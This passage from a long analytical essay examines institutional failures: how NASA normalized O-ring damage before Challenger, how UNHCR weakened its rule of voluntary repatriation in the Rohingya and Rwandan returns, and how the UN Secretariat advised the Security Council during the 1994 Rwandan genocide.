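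The repetition is good evidence that replacing the managers was not enough. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, so the board did not reach its conclusions independently of her. Some of the board's findings also fit her account of *Challenger* badly. The board found that schedule pressure had directly affected how managers handled the foam strike, and that an informal chain of command had operated outside NASA's rules.

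### Did managers simply overrule the engineers?

The Presidential Commission explained *Challenger* more simply. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission's verdict as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. On this reading, the causes were mostly material (a contract and a launch schedule), and culture played little part.

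Much of the record supports this. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and warned of a "catastrophe of the highest order". In October another Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, opened a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!" Vaughan replies that "catastrophe" was a routine category at NASA, applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. That may explain why Boisjoly used the word, but hardly why he was afraid. But he also testified that test results had given him some comfort about flying in normal conditions.

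Vaughan also objects to the commission's choice of witnesses. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. This would tend to exaggerate the split between engineers and managers, although Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the participants, only Boisjoly rejected her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

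Vaughan's account explains well why, from 1981 to 1985, engineers and managers together kept accepting damage that the design did not allow. The other account better fits the night before the launch, when the engineers objected and managers with a customer waiting on the call overruled them. Even then, Mulloy could treat the launch as ordinary and demand proof of danger because NASA had already flown so often with damaged rings.

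### Can a good culture prevent such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will occasionally fail however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that a small fault spreads before anyone understands it. Extra safety devices may add to the complexity. High-reliability theorists, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, drew a more hopeful lesson from aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents were rarer than the danger would suggest. They credited constant training, backup systems, close attention to small errors, and letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

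*Challenger* fits poorly with both Perrow's normal accident theory and high-reliability theory. A single known part failed in a way that engineers had described in writing, so the accident was hardly unforeseeable in Perrow's sense. But NASA had many of the safeguards that high-reliability theorists recommend, including open reviews at four levels and a backup ring. The backup arguably made matters worse, since engineers tolerated damage to the primary ring partly because they relied on the secondary.

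After *Columbia*, the investigation board leaned towards the high-reliability side. It wanted managers to defer more to engineers, and an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Vaughan later studied air traffic control as a contrasting case, which the note on her in Vaughan (2024) describes as an organization that "gets it (mostly) right". But controllers handle aircraft all day and can see within minutes when two come too close, while NASA had flown 24 missions in almost five years. A culture that works well with constant feedback may help much less when failures are rare or slow to appear, as they usually are for an agency that decides, for instance, whether refugees can safely go home.

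## How the UN refugee agency loosened the rule of voluntary return

UNHCR's safety rule is that refugees should go home only when they choose to. Barnett and Finnemore suspected that the agency had loosened this rule bit by bit, as NASA did with its standard for the O-rings. Researchers have since read many of the agency's internal papers, which only partly support that suspicion.

### Who decides when it is safe

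States that join the 1951 Refugee Convention promise not to send refugees back to places where their lives or freedom would be in danger. Lawyers call this rule non-refoulement and regard it as binding even on states that have not joined, such as Bangladesh and Myanmar.

The requirement that refugees agree to go home comes from UNHCR's 1950 statute and later conclusions of its Executive Committee, whose members are governments, rather than from the Convention. Conclusion 18, *Voluntary Repatriation* (1980), stresses the "essentially voluntary character" of repatriation, although it also calls repatriation generally the most appropriate solution. Conclusion 40 (1985) allows repatriation only at the refugees' "freely expressed wish" and calls for "absolute safety".

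Under non-refoulement, officials can judge whether a country is safe, whereas the voluntary rule leaves that judgement to the refugees, who can stay even if officials think their fears are out of date. The lawyer James Hathaway argued that the Convention gives refugees no such veto, and that a state may withdraw refugee status once it finds that they would be protected at home. The Convention has a clause for this, but governments agreed that the change at home had to be "profound and enduring". According to *Back to where you once belonged* (Long, 2013), a historical review that UNHCR commissioned, the agency invoked the clause only 21 times between 1973 and 1999. Most of the disputed returns took place when conditions at home had supposedly improved but nobody was ready to declare the danger over.

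Western governments originally liked refugees' veto over their own return because it kept people from being sent back to communist countries. UNHCR's predecessor resettled a million refugees between 1946 and 1952 and helped only 73,000 to go home.

### From voluntary to "imposed" return

Chimni (1999), in *From resettlement to involuntary repatriation*, describes how the standard of voluntary return changed once Cold War politics no longer favoured exile. From 1985, governments and UNHCR promoted voluntary repatriation as the main solution. In 1993 the concept of "safe return" entered the debate from Western Europe, where states had given temporary protection to people from the former Yugoslavia. It required only that the home country be safe, which the host state could decide. In September 1996 Dennis McNamara, the head of UNHCR's Division of International Protection, spoke publicly of "imposed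 return", in which refugees might be sent back against their will to conditions that were "less than optimal".

McNamara cited pressure from host states and too little money to care for refugees. Chimni accepts these as the real reasons and blames rich countries for them. They were keeping asylum seekers out while paying too little to the poor countries that housed most refugees, so they had lost the moral standing to object when those countries sent people home.

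Long found that UNHCR officials had been working on a new doctrine since 1992. In one internal paper, they proposed replacing voluntary repatriation with "returnability", which would depend on an outside assessment of security in the home country. They complained that the old doctrine made the agency's planning and credibility dependent on individual refugees' decisions. A March 1996 draft annex to the agency's repatriation handbook set out guidelines for imposed return. By the end of April, the High Commissioner, Sadako Ogata, had agreed to include the idea after a further review.

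Other staff opposed it. One said that in Tajikistan, where refugees were returning to supposedly "less than optimal" conditions, nobody could guarantee even their right to life. Several said that repatriation under duress was refoulement and that UNHCR should call it that. The annex never appeared, and the 1996 handbook says that the involuntary return of refugees would in practice amount to refoulement. By 1998 McNamara himself was defending the conditions on return, telling a conference that it was their role to get in the way of impatient politicians.

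### The Rohingya returns from Bangladesh

The written rule therefore survived, but it had already failed to protect a large group of refugees. About 250,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, fled to Bangladesh in 1991 and 1992 and reported forced labour, rape, torture and killings by the army. Jeff Crisp's *‘Primitive people’*, published by Humanitarian Practice Network, and work by a researcher at the Stimson Center in Washington (Dock, 2020) both use UNHCR's archives to reconstruct what happened next.

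Bangladesh began negotiating their return in November 1991, while people were still crossing the border. It wanted repatriation to start by May 1992 and finish within six months. At first UNHCR stood firm. In May 1992 a senior official wrote that the agency should be ready to "leave the scene" if it could not stop an unacceptable repatriation. Refugees reported that Bangladeshi officials threatened them or confiscated their identity papers until they agreed to go. In November and December 1992, 84 percent of returns took place without UNHCR supervision, and in December the agency withdrew in protest.

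The protest worked for a while. After harsh criticism from abroad, Bangladesh signed a memorandum in May 1993 that gave UNHCR free access to the refugees and allowed it to interview them individually. In exchange, UNHCR promised to "motivate refugees to return home". That November, UNHCR signed a memorandum with Myanmar that let it work there too. Myanmar promised returnees freedom of movement "in conformity with the existing laws and regulations". Those laws denied free movement to most Rohingya, because Myanmar did not recognize them as citizens, but a UNHCR official dismissed the clause as a "minor technical issue".

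Returns stalled once the interviews started. In March 1994 Bangladesh's home minister asked UNHCR for a new approach that would include involuntary return, and by the end of April the government was threatening not to renew the memorandum. Some UNHCR officials wanted to relieve the pressure by sending people back faster.

The agency's field staff objected in writing. In February 1994, staff in Myanmar warned headquarters not to raise refugees' hopes, since the projects meant to help returnees did not exist yet. On 27 April, staff in Cox's Bazar, the Bangladeshi district where the camps were located, wrote that without individual interviews the government could force people back, with "a substantial risk of refoulement". One officer noted that the refugees, who heard from relatives at home, knew more about conditions in Myanmar than UNHCR did.

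On 24 July headquarters gave the Cox's Bazar office "full authority" to increase the numbers substantially. The agency replaced the interviews with mass registration, so refugees who wanted to stay had to come forward and decline. Few felt able to, and by mid-1995 about 200,000 had returned to Myanmar.

UNHCR's headquarters said that 95 percent of the refugees wanted to go. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran its own survey and found that 63 percent did not want to return and that 65 percent did not know they could refuse. Neither survey can have measured people's wishes very well, because refugees had told another organization that June that officials beat or jailed those who said no, and because MSF was a critic of the operation. But people who do not know they may refuse have not consented by registering, so the 65 percent figure is hard for UNHCR to dismiss.

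Human Rights Watch's *Ensuring that Repatriation Is Voluntary* reports that UNHCR accepted in 1994 that the basic situation in Myanmar had not changed. The agency argued, however, that the violence the Rohingya had fled was over and that they now suffered only what everyone else there suffered. Human Rights Watch found evidence of arrests, disappearances and forced labour aimed specifically at them. Between February and May 1996, about 10,000 more Rohingya arrived in Bangladesh. UNHCR's representative there publicly called them all economic migrants, while the agency cited the repatriation as a success.

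Crisp quotes an unpublished internal assessment in which UNHCR's managers in Bangladesh describe feeling trapped between headquarters, which wanted returns, and field staff, some of whom wanted to leave the operation. Headquarters did not always compromise reluctantly. At a meeting in 1993, a senior official had said of the refugees, "These are primitive people," and added that they would go where they were told to go.

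### Tanzania in December 1996

More than half a million Rwandans were living in Tanzania in late 1996. Most were Hutu who had fled after the 1994 genocide of Rwanda's Tutsi minority, and some of the killers lived among them. In November, attacks on the camps in neighbouring Zaire drove about 500,000 other Rwandans home in a few days, but nobody was attacking the camps in Tanzania.

Early in December, UNHCR and the Tanzanian government issued a joint statement to the refugees. According to Amnesty International's *Rwanda/Tanzania*, the government said in the statement that all Rwandans could now return safely and that it expected them to leave by 31 December. Amnesty International's *Human Rights Overlooked in Mass Repatriation* objected that the statement offered nothing to people who still had reason to be afraid, and called this unprecedented. Elsewhere, UNHCR had made some provision for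 identifying refugees who might be at risk.

By 12 December more than 300,000 people had left the camps, most of them walking east, away from Rwanda. Amnesty International's *More than 500,000 Rwandese refugees in Tanzania* (1996) attributed the flight to the joint statement. UNHCR's *Rwandan refugees* (1996), a press release of 16 December, blamed "extremist forces" and presented the deadline as Tanzania's announcement, without mentioning that UNHCR had put its name to it. Both explanations may be true. Leaders who feared trial in Rwanda had strong reason to organize a march into the interior, and ordinary families had reason to join because the deadline allowed no exceptions.

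From about 14 December, Tanzanian security forces turned the refugees round and sent them towards the border. They also kept UNHCR and most other aid organizations out of the camps for several days. On 16 December, UNHCR's field officers counted as many as 15,000 people crossing into Rwanda in an hour. By then, Rwanda was holding about 90,000 people without trial, including more than 1,000 who had just returned from Zaire and Tanzania.

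Governments wanted this outcome. Tanzania was tired of repeated influxes of refugees and of foreign donors' reluctance to pay for the camps. The United States and Britain were demanding that the region's camps close, and argued for reducing food aid first. Rwanda wanted its citizens back. But Long also identifies Assistant High Commissioner Sergio Vieira de Mello as an architect of the policy inside UNHCR. He wanted to "find a way out" of the crisis and regarded voluntariness as a principle the agency could not hold to there. Critics had blamed the disaster in Zaire partly on two years of humanitarian inaction, and UNHCR was anxious to be seen to act.

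### The "repatriation culture"

Michael Barnett interviewed UNHCR officials in Geneva about how their policy had changed. In Forced Migration Review's *UNHCR and the ethics of repatriation*, he describes a "repatriation culture", meaning a vocabulary, an office structure, and formal and informal rules that made return seem proper under looser conditions than before. One official told him that the agency's ethical limit was never physically forcing anyone to return. Barnett expected many of the official's colleagues to set a limit closer to the original rule, but did not think the view was unusual.

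He found two groups within UNHCR. The legalists, whom he calls "fundamentalists", insisted on refugees' rights and feared that the agency would lose its independence from governments. The pragmatists wanted to work with governments and thought that the agency had listened too much to lawyers and too little to people who knew the regions. A reorganization strengthened the pragmatists because regional offices no longer had to report directly to the Protection Division, where the legalists were strongest. Officials also began to speak of "voluntariness". "Voluntary" had meant that refugees consented, but "voluntariness" did not require consent if conditions at home had improved or seemed likely to.

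Staff also judged repatriation by the number of people who went home. A 1995 internal paper, which Long quotes, criticized this as "quasi-stakhanovist", after the Soviet campaign to exceed production quotas, and said that deadlines and daily quotas had become the objectives. Two senior officials recommended that the whole Cox's Bazar office concentrate on repatriation and put its other normal work second. In a 2004 email to colleagues, someone on the Angolan operation was still writing about "the importance of numbers". The same email described old trucks without spare parts and returnees who might not get the food they had been promised.

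In Bangladesh and Tanzania, governments were mainly responsible for forcing refugees to return. The clearest evidence that UNHCR staff could themselves coerce refugees comes from northern Afghanistan, where the agency's local office ran a camp for refugees from Tajikistan. The office first told Human Rights Watch that it was reducing rations to correct for inflated headcounts. An officer there later admitted that the cuts planned for late 1995 and early 1996 were meant to push the refugees into the "voluntary" repatriation programme.

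The pragmatists had a moral case as well as a political one. "The priests care more about refugee law than they do about the refugees themselves," one of them told Barnett. A camp can be more dangerous than home, and militants may stop people from leaving it. If a government is going to expel refugees anyway, an agency that withdraws can no longer help them. Human Rights Watch, though critical of UNHCR, found some support for this argument in southern Tajikistan, where many returnees said abuses had fallen when the agency was visible in their village. Many refugees who returned in the 1990s also plainly wanted to go home. Between 1992 and 1995, about 1.7 million Mozambicans returned after a civil war, most with little or no help from UNHCR.

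This argument depends on officials knowing more than the refugees do. In the Rohingya operation they knew less, and their colleagues had told them so. The argument also depends on the expulsion happening whatever UNHCR does, but Long points out that governments may be more willing to threaten expulsion if they know that UNHCR will help carry it out.

### Gradual drift or surrender?

The first Rohingya exodus casts doubt on the idea that UNHCR once kept to the rule and gradually loosened it. About 200,000 people fled to Bangladesh in 1978. Within months, Bangladesh and Burma agreed to send them back without consulting the refugees, and Bangladesh began to withhold food that was readily available in the country. About 10,000 refugees died. Alan Lindquist, who ran UNHCR's office in Cox's Bazar, wrote in 1979 that the policy had become one of "starving the refugees into leaving", and that no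 head of a UN agency had objected.

UNHCR's senior staff privately agreed that the refugees should go back as soon as possible. In public, the agency claimed it was not responsible for checking whether they wanted to return. Two field officers who tried to raise the alarm were taken off the operation. Almost all the refugees had returned by the end of 1979, and the Executive Committee adopted Conclusion 18 in October 1980.

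Long describes similar bargains in the early 1980s over Cambodians in Thailand and Ethiopians in Djibouti, where UNHCR accepted returns that were not fully voluntary because it expected the refugees to be deported otherwise. Governments were strengthening the written rule while they and the agency were breaking it. UNHCR's withdrawal from Bangladesh in December 1992 was stricter than anything it had done there in 1978, but it abandoned that position in less than two years. Its standards changed much less steadily than NASA's growing tolerance of damaged O-rings.

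UNHCR's officials were also more aware of the risk they were taking than NASA's engineers, who mostly believed until the last night that the joint was safe enough to fly. UNHCR's field staff warned headquarters in writing that mass registration risked refoulement, and headquarters went ahead under an explicit threat from Bangladesh. According to Dock, senior officials kept the promise of voluntary return in the memorandum partly because removing it would have brought criticism from member states and from within the agency. This looks more like giving in to a government and concealing it than forgetting a rule.

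Normalization explains other parts of the record better. Long found that UNHCR defended its involvement in nearly every disputed return as the least bad option, and each use of that argument set a precedent for the next. The worst example is withholding food. In 1978 a government withheld food and the agency acquiesced. By 1995 one of the agency's own offices was cutting rations to get people to leave. A UNHCR evaluation published the next year called such cuts "the antithesis of everything UNHCR stands for".

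The agency was less helpless than the word "surrender" implies. Dock, drawing on Lindquist, reports that UNHCR announced the death toll in January 1979, after which Bangladesh raised rations and admitted foreign medical workers, and the death rate halved. Crisp dates a similar announcement to January 1980, after the returns had ended and too late to save anyone, but Lindquist's report dates from June 1979, so the earlier date is probably right for the events he describes. Publicity worked again in 1992, when criticism from abroad brought Bangladesh back to negotiations. UNHCR had some leverage in both cases, but in 1992, at least, that leverage depended on other governments caring enough to complain.

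### Returns in 2025 and the new target

About 745,000 more Rohingya fled to Bangladesh from August 2017. When the governments of Bangladesh and Myanmar tried to start returns in August 2019, UNHCR consulted the refugees listed for return and found that none of them wanted to go, and nobody went. At least in that case, the agency had gone back to asking refugees first.

The rule of voluntary return is now under much heavier pressure. About 4.4 million refugees went home in 2025, up from 1.6 million in 2024. According to UNHCR, that was the second-highest figure in 60 years of records. UNHCR's *Voluntary repatriation and sustainable reintegration* says that many people returned "in adverse circumstances" because conditions in host countries were deteriorating, despite the agency's appeals to those countries. UNHCR gave counselling or information about return to just over a million people, so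 most of the year's returnees went home without either. The agency said it needed $495 million for this work, but it had $104 million.

In 2026 the new High Commissioner, Barham Salih, announced a target for reducing the number of long-term refugees who rely on aid, not the total number of refugees. One UNHCR statement quotes him as wanting to "cut by half, within ten years" the number in protracted displacement, but UNHCR's *The 50 by 35 vision* sets a narrower target. Of the world's 41.6 million refugees, about 25 million have been in exile for five years or more, and 14.5 million of those rely on aid for their basic needs. The agency wants to help more than half of the aid-reliant group in low- and middle-income countries, nearly 8 million people, to "move beyond aid" by 2035. UN News (2026) observed that this was far more than UNHCR could achieve alone.

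Refugees can meet the target without leaving the host country, for example by getting the right to work there and earning enough to reach its national poverty line. UNHCR does not count aid as part of that income, so a donor cannot make refugees meet this test simply by stopping their rations. But the agency also says that voluntary returns "must be the primary solution", and the safeguard is weaker for returns, because a family that goes home leaves the aid-reliant group whether it wanted to return or had run out of food. Someone has to talk to the family before it leaves to find out which, but by January 2026 the agency had lost 6,600 positions, more than a third of its workforce, according to UNHCR's *Global Report 2025* (2026).

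## Peacekeeping rules and the UN Secretariat during the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians in Rwanda murdered about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The UN had some 2,500 peacekeepers there when the killing began. Their commander had told UN headquarters three months earlier that a militia might be planning to exterminate Tutsi. Two weeks into the genocide, the Security Council voted to withdraw most of his troops.

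As in the Rohingya operation, headquarters had overruled written warnings from field staff. The record is unusually full because the United Nations (1999) opened its archives to an independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister.

### Consent, impartiality and self-defence

UN peacekeeping had three rules in 1993. The parties to a conflict had to consent to the peacekeepers' presence, the peacekeepers had to be impartial, and they could use force only in self-defense. A few hundred lightly armed soldiers can stand between two armies only while neither army has a reason to attack them. If they take sides, they lose one party's consent and are then too weak to protect themselves or anyone else.

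The rules give a commander little help when people on one side start murdering civilians.

By 1993 the Security Council had allowed wider use of force in some civil wars, including Somalia's. Gunmen in Mogadishu killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers in June, and 18 American soldiers died there after a raid in early October. President Clinton later put strict conditions on US support for peacekeeping, and a UN commission that investigated the deaths advised the UN against enforcement in internal conflicts. The Carlsson inquiry found that Somalia also made the Secretariat more cautious about taking risks and interpreting mandates. The Secretariat was also overstretched, with about 70,000 peacekeepers to manage and more than $1 billion in unpaid contributions. Because governments and UN staff became cautious at the same time, it is hard to tell whose caution determined what happened in Rwanda.

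### A small mission with a narrow mandate

In August 1993 Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mostly Tutsi rebel army, signed a peace agreement at Arusha in Tanzania. Both sides wanted a neutral force that would guarantee security throughout the country, track down arms caches and recover weapons from civilians. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the UN's reconnaissance team, estimated that this would take 4,500 troops. The Secretariat doubted, probably with good reason, that the Security Council would approve that many. The US delegation had suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and even France, which favoured a mission, thought 1,000 would be enough. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked for 2,548.

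The Council created the United Nations Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR) on 5 October, two days after the Mogadishu raid. Boutros-Ghali had proposed that the mission help recover weapons, but the Council left this out. The United States proposed amendments that weakened the draft further. UNAMIR would only contribute to the security of Kigali, the capital, within a weapons-free area "established by the parties".

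The Secretariat also made mistakes. That August, a UN human rights investigator had reported that killers were targeting Tutsi solely because of their ethnicity, and had raised the question of genocide. Dallaire's team did not know about this report, and he told the inquiry that it would have made him reconsider the number of troops. The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing* attributes the neglect of the report to an overstretched Secretariat that was focusing on countries where the UN already had a presence.

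In November, Dallaire sent headquarters draft rules of engagement that would have required UNAMIR to use "all available means" to halt ethnically motivated crimes such as executions. Headquarters never formally answered. The Secretary-General's military adviser, Maurice Baril, told the inquiry that he had thought the draft was good, but that headquarters had no procedure for approving such rules. Dallaire assumed the rules were in force. Another senior officer in the mission thought them unrealistic and ignored them.

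### The cable of 11 January

Dallaire, by then the mission's commander, sent New York a cable dated 11 January 1994, which arrived on the evening of the 10th because of the time difference. It described an informant from the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia, who said the militia had trained 1,700 men. The informant said he had orders to register all Tutsi in Kigali, and he suspected that this was for their extermination. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also said the militia planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in UNAMIR. He offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected his family.

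Dallaire wrote that he intended to act within 36 hours. He asked for guidance only on protecting the informant, and admitted that the offer might be a trap. Headquarters replied the same evening, ordering UNAMIR to do nothing until it received clear guidance. Iqbal Riza had drafted the reply, which went out in the name of his superior, Kofi Annan, the head of the Department of Peacekeeping Operations. Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, the Secretary-General's special representative in Rwanda, then told New York that the informant would have to distribute the weapons within 24 to 48 hours. He added that Rwanda's prime minister-designate, who had arranged the contact, had total confidence in the informant.

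Headquarters refused to allow the raid because it considered the raid beyond UNAMIR's mandate. It told Booh Booh and Dallaire to brief the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States, then take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, on the assumption that he knew nothing about it, and give him 48 hours to report what he had done. Headquarters wrote that its overriding concern was to avoid anything that might lead to "the use of force and unanticipated repercussions".

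Habyarimana denied all knowledge, although Dallaire had complained to him about arms distribution only a week earlier. He promised to investigate but never reported back. Booh Booh heard that the president of the ruling party had responded by ordering faster distribution of weapons, but still thought confronting the party had been a good idea.

Dallaire kept arguing about the mandate. According to *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014), he pointed out on 31 January that the Arusha agreement authorized peacekeepers to help recover illegal weapons. The Council, however, had deliberately given UNAMIR a smaller role. The inquiry saw no reason to criticize headquarters for refusing the raid on these grounds, but it did criticize the follow-up. Annan and Riza did not brief the Secretary-General about the cable, and nobody informed the Council. When it became clear in early February that Habyarimana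 had done nothing, headquarters still held that UNAMIR could not seize weapons. The inquiry found no evidence that headquarters ever told the Council that this was a dangerous gap in the mandate.

On 2 February Booh Booh joined Dallaire in asking for operations against confirmed arms caches. Headquarters answered that UNAMIR could monitor the recovery of weapons but could not "take an active role". Meanwhile, Boutros-Ghali was threatening to withdraw the mission unless Rwanda's parties formed the transitional government they had promised. The inquiry thought this threat might have encouraged extremists to obstruct the peace process, since the militia wanted the UN to leave.

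### The killing begins

On the evening of 6 April, attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it approached Kigali. Within hours the Presidential Guard and the militia were setting up roadblocks and killing opposition politicians and Tutsi. The next morning Dallaire told Riza that he might need to use force to save the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. Riza confirmed that UNAMIR was not to fire until fired upon. Rwandan soldiers found and shot her. They also took the Belgian peacekeepers guarding her to an army camp and killed ten of them, much as the informant had predicted.

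Belgium, France, Italy and the United States sent forces to evacuate foreigners. On 9 April headquarters told Dallaire to help with the evacuation. He was to try not to compromise his impartiality or exceed his mandate, but he could do either at his discretion if this was "essential for the evacuation of foreign nationals". The inquiry could find no consistent orders on protecting Rwandan civilians.

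About 2,000 people had taken refuge with Belgian peacekeepers at a technical school in Kigali. On 11 April, the Belgians left after French troops had evacuated the foreigners there. Soldiers and militiamen waiting outside then massacred many of those who remained. The order to leave seems to have come from the Belgian command within UNAMIR rather than from Dallaire or New York.

UNAMIR was in no state to fight a long battle. On 8 April most of its units had one or two days of drinking water and at most two days of rations. Within days the Bangladeshi contingent stopped responding to Dallaire's orders.

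### What the Secretariat told the Council

In the same cable of 8 April, Booh Booh and Dallaire described a "very well planned, organized, deliberate and conducted campaign of terror", which included massacres of Tutsi. Headquarters replied the next day that UNAMIR could not carry out its mandate in these conditions and might have to withdraw.

On 12 April Belgium's foreign minister told Boutros-Ghali that his country was pulling out and wanted the whole mission to leave with it. Boutros-Ghali wrote to the Council the next day that UNAMIR's work would become "untenable" unless Belgium changed its mind or another country sent equally well-equipped troops. His representative on the Council, Chinmaya Gharekhan, told colleagues that the Secretary-General had never recommended withdrawal, but Belgium was lobbying Council members for it.

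Nigeria, speaking for the non-aligned members of the Council, had already proposed strengthening the mission, but the two options that Riza presented on 14 April did not include reinforcement. UNAMIR could stay for three weeks without the Belgians, or shrink immediately to a small political office with some observers and a company of troops. Both options assumed a cease-fire between the army and the RPF. On 18 April, with no cease-fire in prospect, the peacekeeping department planned to advise the Council to consider complete withdrawal. Dallaire asked to keep at least 250 people, since leaving altogether would look like "deserting the sinking ship". The Secretariat did not add reinforcement to the options until the evening of 19 April.

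On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut UNAMIR to about 270. Nigeria said that the non-aligned members preferred reinforcement but could not support it without the political will. The British delegate said that Somalia had shown how quickly conditions could become dangerous. Boutros-Ghali maintained that his spokesman had announced his preference for a stronger force. The inquiry thought he could have argued for it much harder in the Council.

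Eight days later he asked the Council to reconsider and to think about using force to stop the massacres, which had by then killed an estimated 200,000 people. The Council did not authorize 5,500 troops until 17 May, after the United States had sought the explicit consent of the parties and a slower deployment. Few governments offered soldiers, and UNAMIR had 550 troops on 25 July, a week after the RPF had taken control of almost the whole country.

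### Barnett's argument

Michael Barnett worked at the US mission to the UN in 1993 and 1994 and covered Rwanda there for much of the genocide. By his own account, he accepted the case for staying out at the time. Barnett (2016), in *Eyewitness to a Genocide*, a book first published in 2002, tries to explain how well-informed officials could have thought this right. He and Finnemore developed the argument in the Rwanda chapter of *Rules for the World*. In outline, it runs as follows:

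1. Secretariat staff had information that civilians were in grave danger and, from early April, that killers were murdering them systematically.
2. Staff had discretion over what they reported to the Security Council and which options they offered it.
3. They interpreted events through the categories of peacekeeping, and so saw a civil war that needed a cease-fire.
4. They believed that inaction was right because another failure after Somalia could have ruined peacekeeping and threatened the UN itself.

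If this is true, the Secretariat's conduct was a pathology in the strict sense. Its officials, who were neither lazy nor indifferent, failed Rwandans while doing what their organization had taught them was responsible.

### How much did staff know?

The January cable, later known as the "genocide fax", is weak evidence that headquarters knew a genocide was coming. Dobbs used records from the international criminal tribunal for Rwanda to identify the cable's informant as Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, a former driver whose mother and wife were Tutsi. Turatsinze exaggerated his importance and falsely claimed that the Rwandan army had given him commando training. His superiors suspected him of selling the militia's guns. The tribunal's judges accepted that the army had armed and trained the militia, but they were not convinced that it did so to exterminate Tutsi. It might have been preparing for another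 war with the RPF.

Other evidence supported the informant. He showed a peacekeeper about 50 automatic rifles inside the ruling party's headquarters. His widow told investigators in 2003 that he had spoken of planned massacres in late 1993 or early 1994. But at the time, UNAMIR had no intelligence unit that could check his claims, and the Belgian military analyst who received them distrusted him as a deserter. As late as 2 March, Dallaire himself discounted suggestions that recent killings in Kigali were ethnically motivated.

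Headquarters had good reason to doubt Turatsinze, but it also had reason to investigate, because other reports, according to the inquiry, described death lists, organized killings and arms distribution. Ambiguity is a much weaker excuse after the cable of 8 April, which directly described massacres of Tutsi.

### Would governments have refused anyway?

The way the Secretariat briefed the Council gave a few officials a great deal of influence. Gharekhan spoke for the Secretary-General, and the departments that followed Rwanda from day to day normally did not attend. Several members complained to the inquiry about the quality of the briefings. Some non-permanent members first understood that they were dealing with genocide through information from non-governmental organizations. Human Rights Watch's *International Responsibility* blames UN staff for failing to inform and guide the Council adequately.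 It also blames Belgium for championing a complete withdrawal and the United States for putting savings ahead of lives.

The most powerful governments depended much less on the Secretariat for information. Belgium, France and the United States all learned of the informant's claims in January. Dobbs found that the Clinton administration was unwilling to take significant risks in Rwanda, and concluded that the Secretariat had carried out the wishes of the Council, particularly its permanent members. The best evidence for this view is the response in May, when governments knew about the massacres and the Secretary-General was asking for troops, but they sent almost none. Presenting the inquiry's findings at the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999), Carlsson said that the "overriding failure" was a lack of resources and commitment.

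Documents released since 2014 have made the American role clearer. *Rwanda Peacekeeping Force Commander Romeo Dallaire* (Fisher, 2015) introduced 85 papers from the Clinton Presidential Library on the US decision to call for UNAMIR's withdrawal. The inquiry had already reported that on 15 April 1994 the US delegation first said it would accept only withdrawal, then agreed to a small remaining force. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has compared cables from several delegations about a US "bombshell" that day. The State Department's own cable on the subject was still partly secret in 2016.

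Newer testimony also gives Barnett some support. In a transcript published by the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, a participant in a meeting of former officials recalled that Boutros-Ghali's April letter had been "extremely influential" in Washington and had helped shape the 15 April instruction to seek full withdrawal. The recollection came years later, and the letter was a response to Belgium's decision to leave. But if it is accurate, the Secretariat's choice of words affected the United States, which supposedly would have refused regardless of what the Secretariat wrote.

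The claim that governments would have refused is also less certain for January and February than for May. Headquarters may well have been right to assume that the Council would not strengthen the mandate, but it never asked. A clear request would have forced members to refuse openly, and supporters of a stronger mission could have cited Dallaire's warnings.

### Genocide or civil war

Barnett's strongest evidence concerns how officials interpreted the killing. For about three weeks they treated a cease-fire between the army and the RPF as the main task, although it would not necessarily have stopped militiamen from killing unarmed families. The inquiry called this "a costly error of judgment" and blamed the Secretariat, UNAMIR's leaders and the Council's members.

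The Secretariat's culture can hardly be the whole explanation, because governments and diplomats who had never worked in peacekeeping also confused the genocide with the real civil war alongside it. War on the Rocks' *Beyond ‘Do Something’* argues that policymakers often misunderstand violence of this kind, and that indifference does not fully explain the world's response. Peacekeeping experience also did not prevent everyone from seeing the difference. On 8 April, Booh Booh and Dallaire described the campaign of terror as distinct from the fighting, but still concentrated on a cease-fire.

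*The Rise and Fall of Bureaucratic Rationalization* (Piiparinen 2008) offers a different bureaucratic explanation that gives more weight to how the Secretariat organized its work than to a shared peacekeeping ethic. Several of the inquiry's findings fit this kind of explanation. Both heads of the UN's political affairs department said they had not seen the January cable when it arrived. Reports from Kigali often described the violence separately from the stalled political talks, so a reader could miss the connection. The officials who knew Rwanda best rarely heard the Council discuss the country.

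The two explanations suggest different reforms. If information got lost between departments, the UN needed better analysts and wider distribution of cables. Those measures would have done little to change the decision on the raid, because Annan and Riza read the cable, recognized its importance and chose caution. Barnett's account seems to explain that decision better, but the division of work may explain more of the failure to see the pattern across months of reports.

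### Protecting the organization

Barnett's most troubling claim is that officials thought inaction was morally right. They feared that another failure like Somalia would end peacekeeping and the UN's ability to help people elsewhere. The argument is serious, and an official could sincerely believe it, because a force that enters a massacre without enough ammunition may lose its own soldiers and save nobody.

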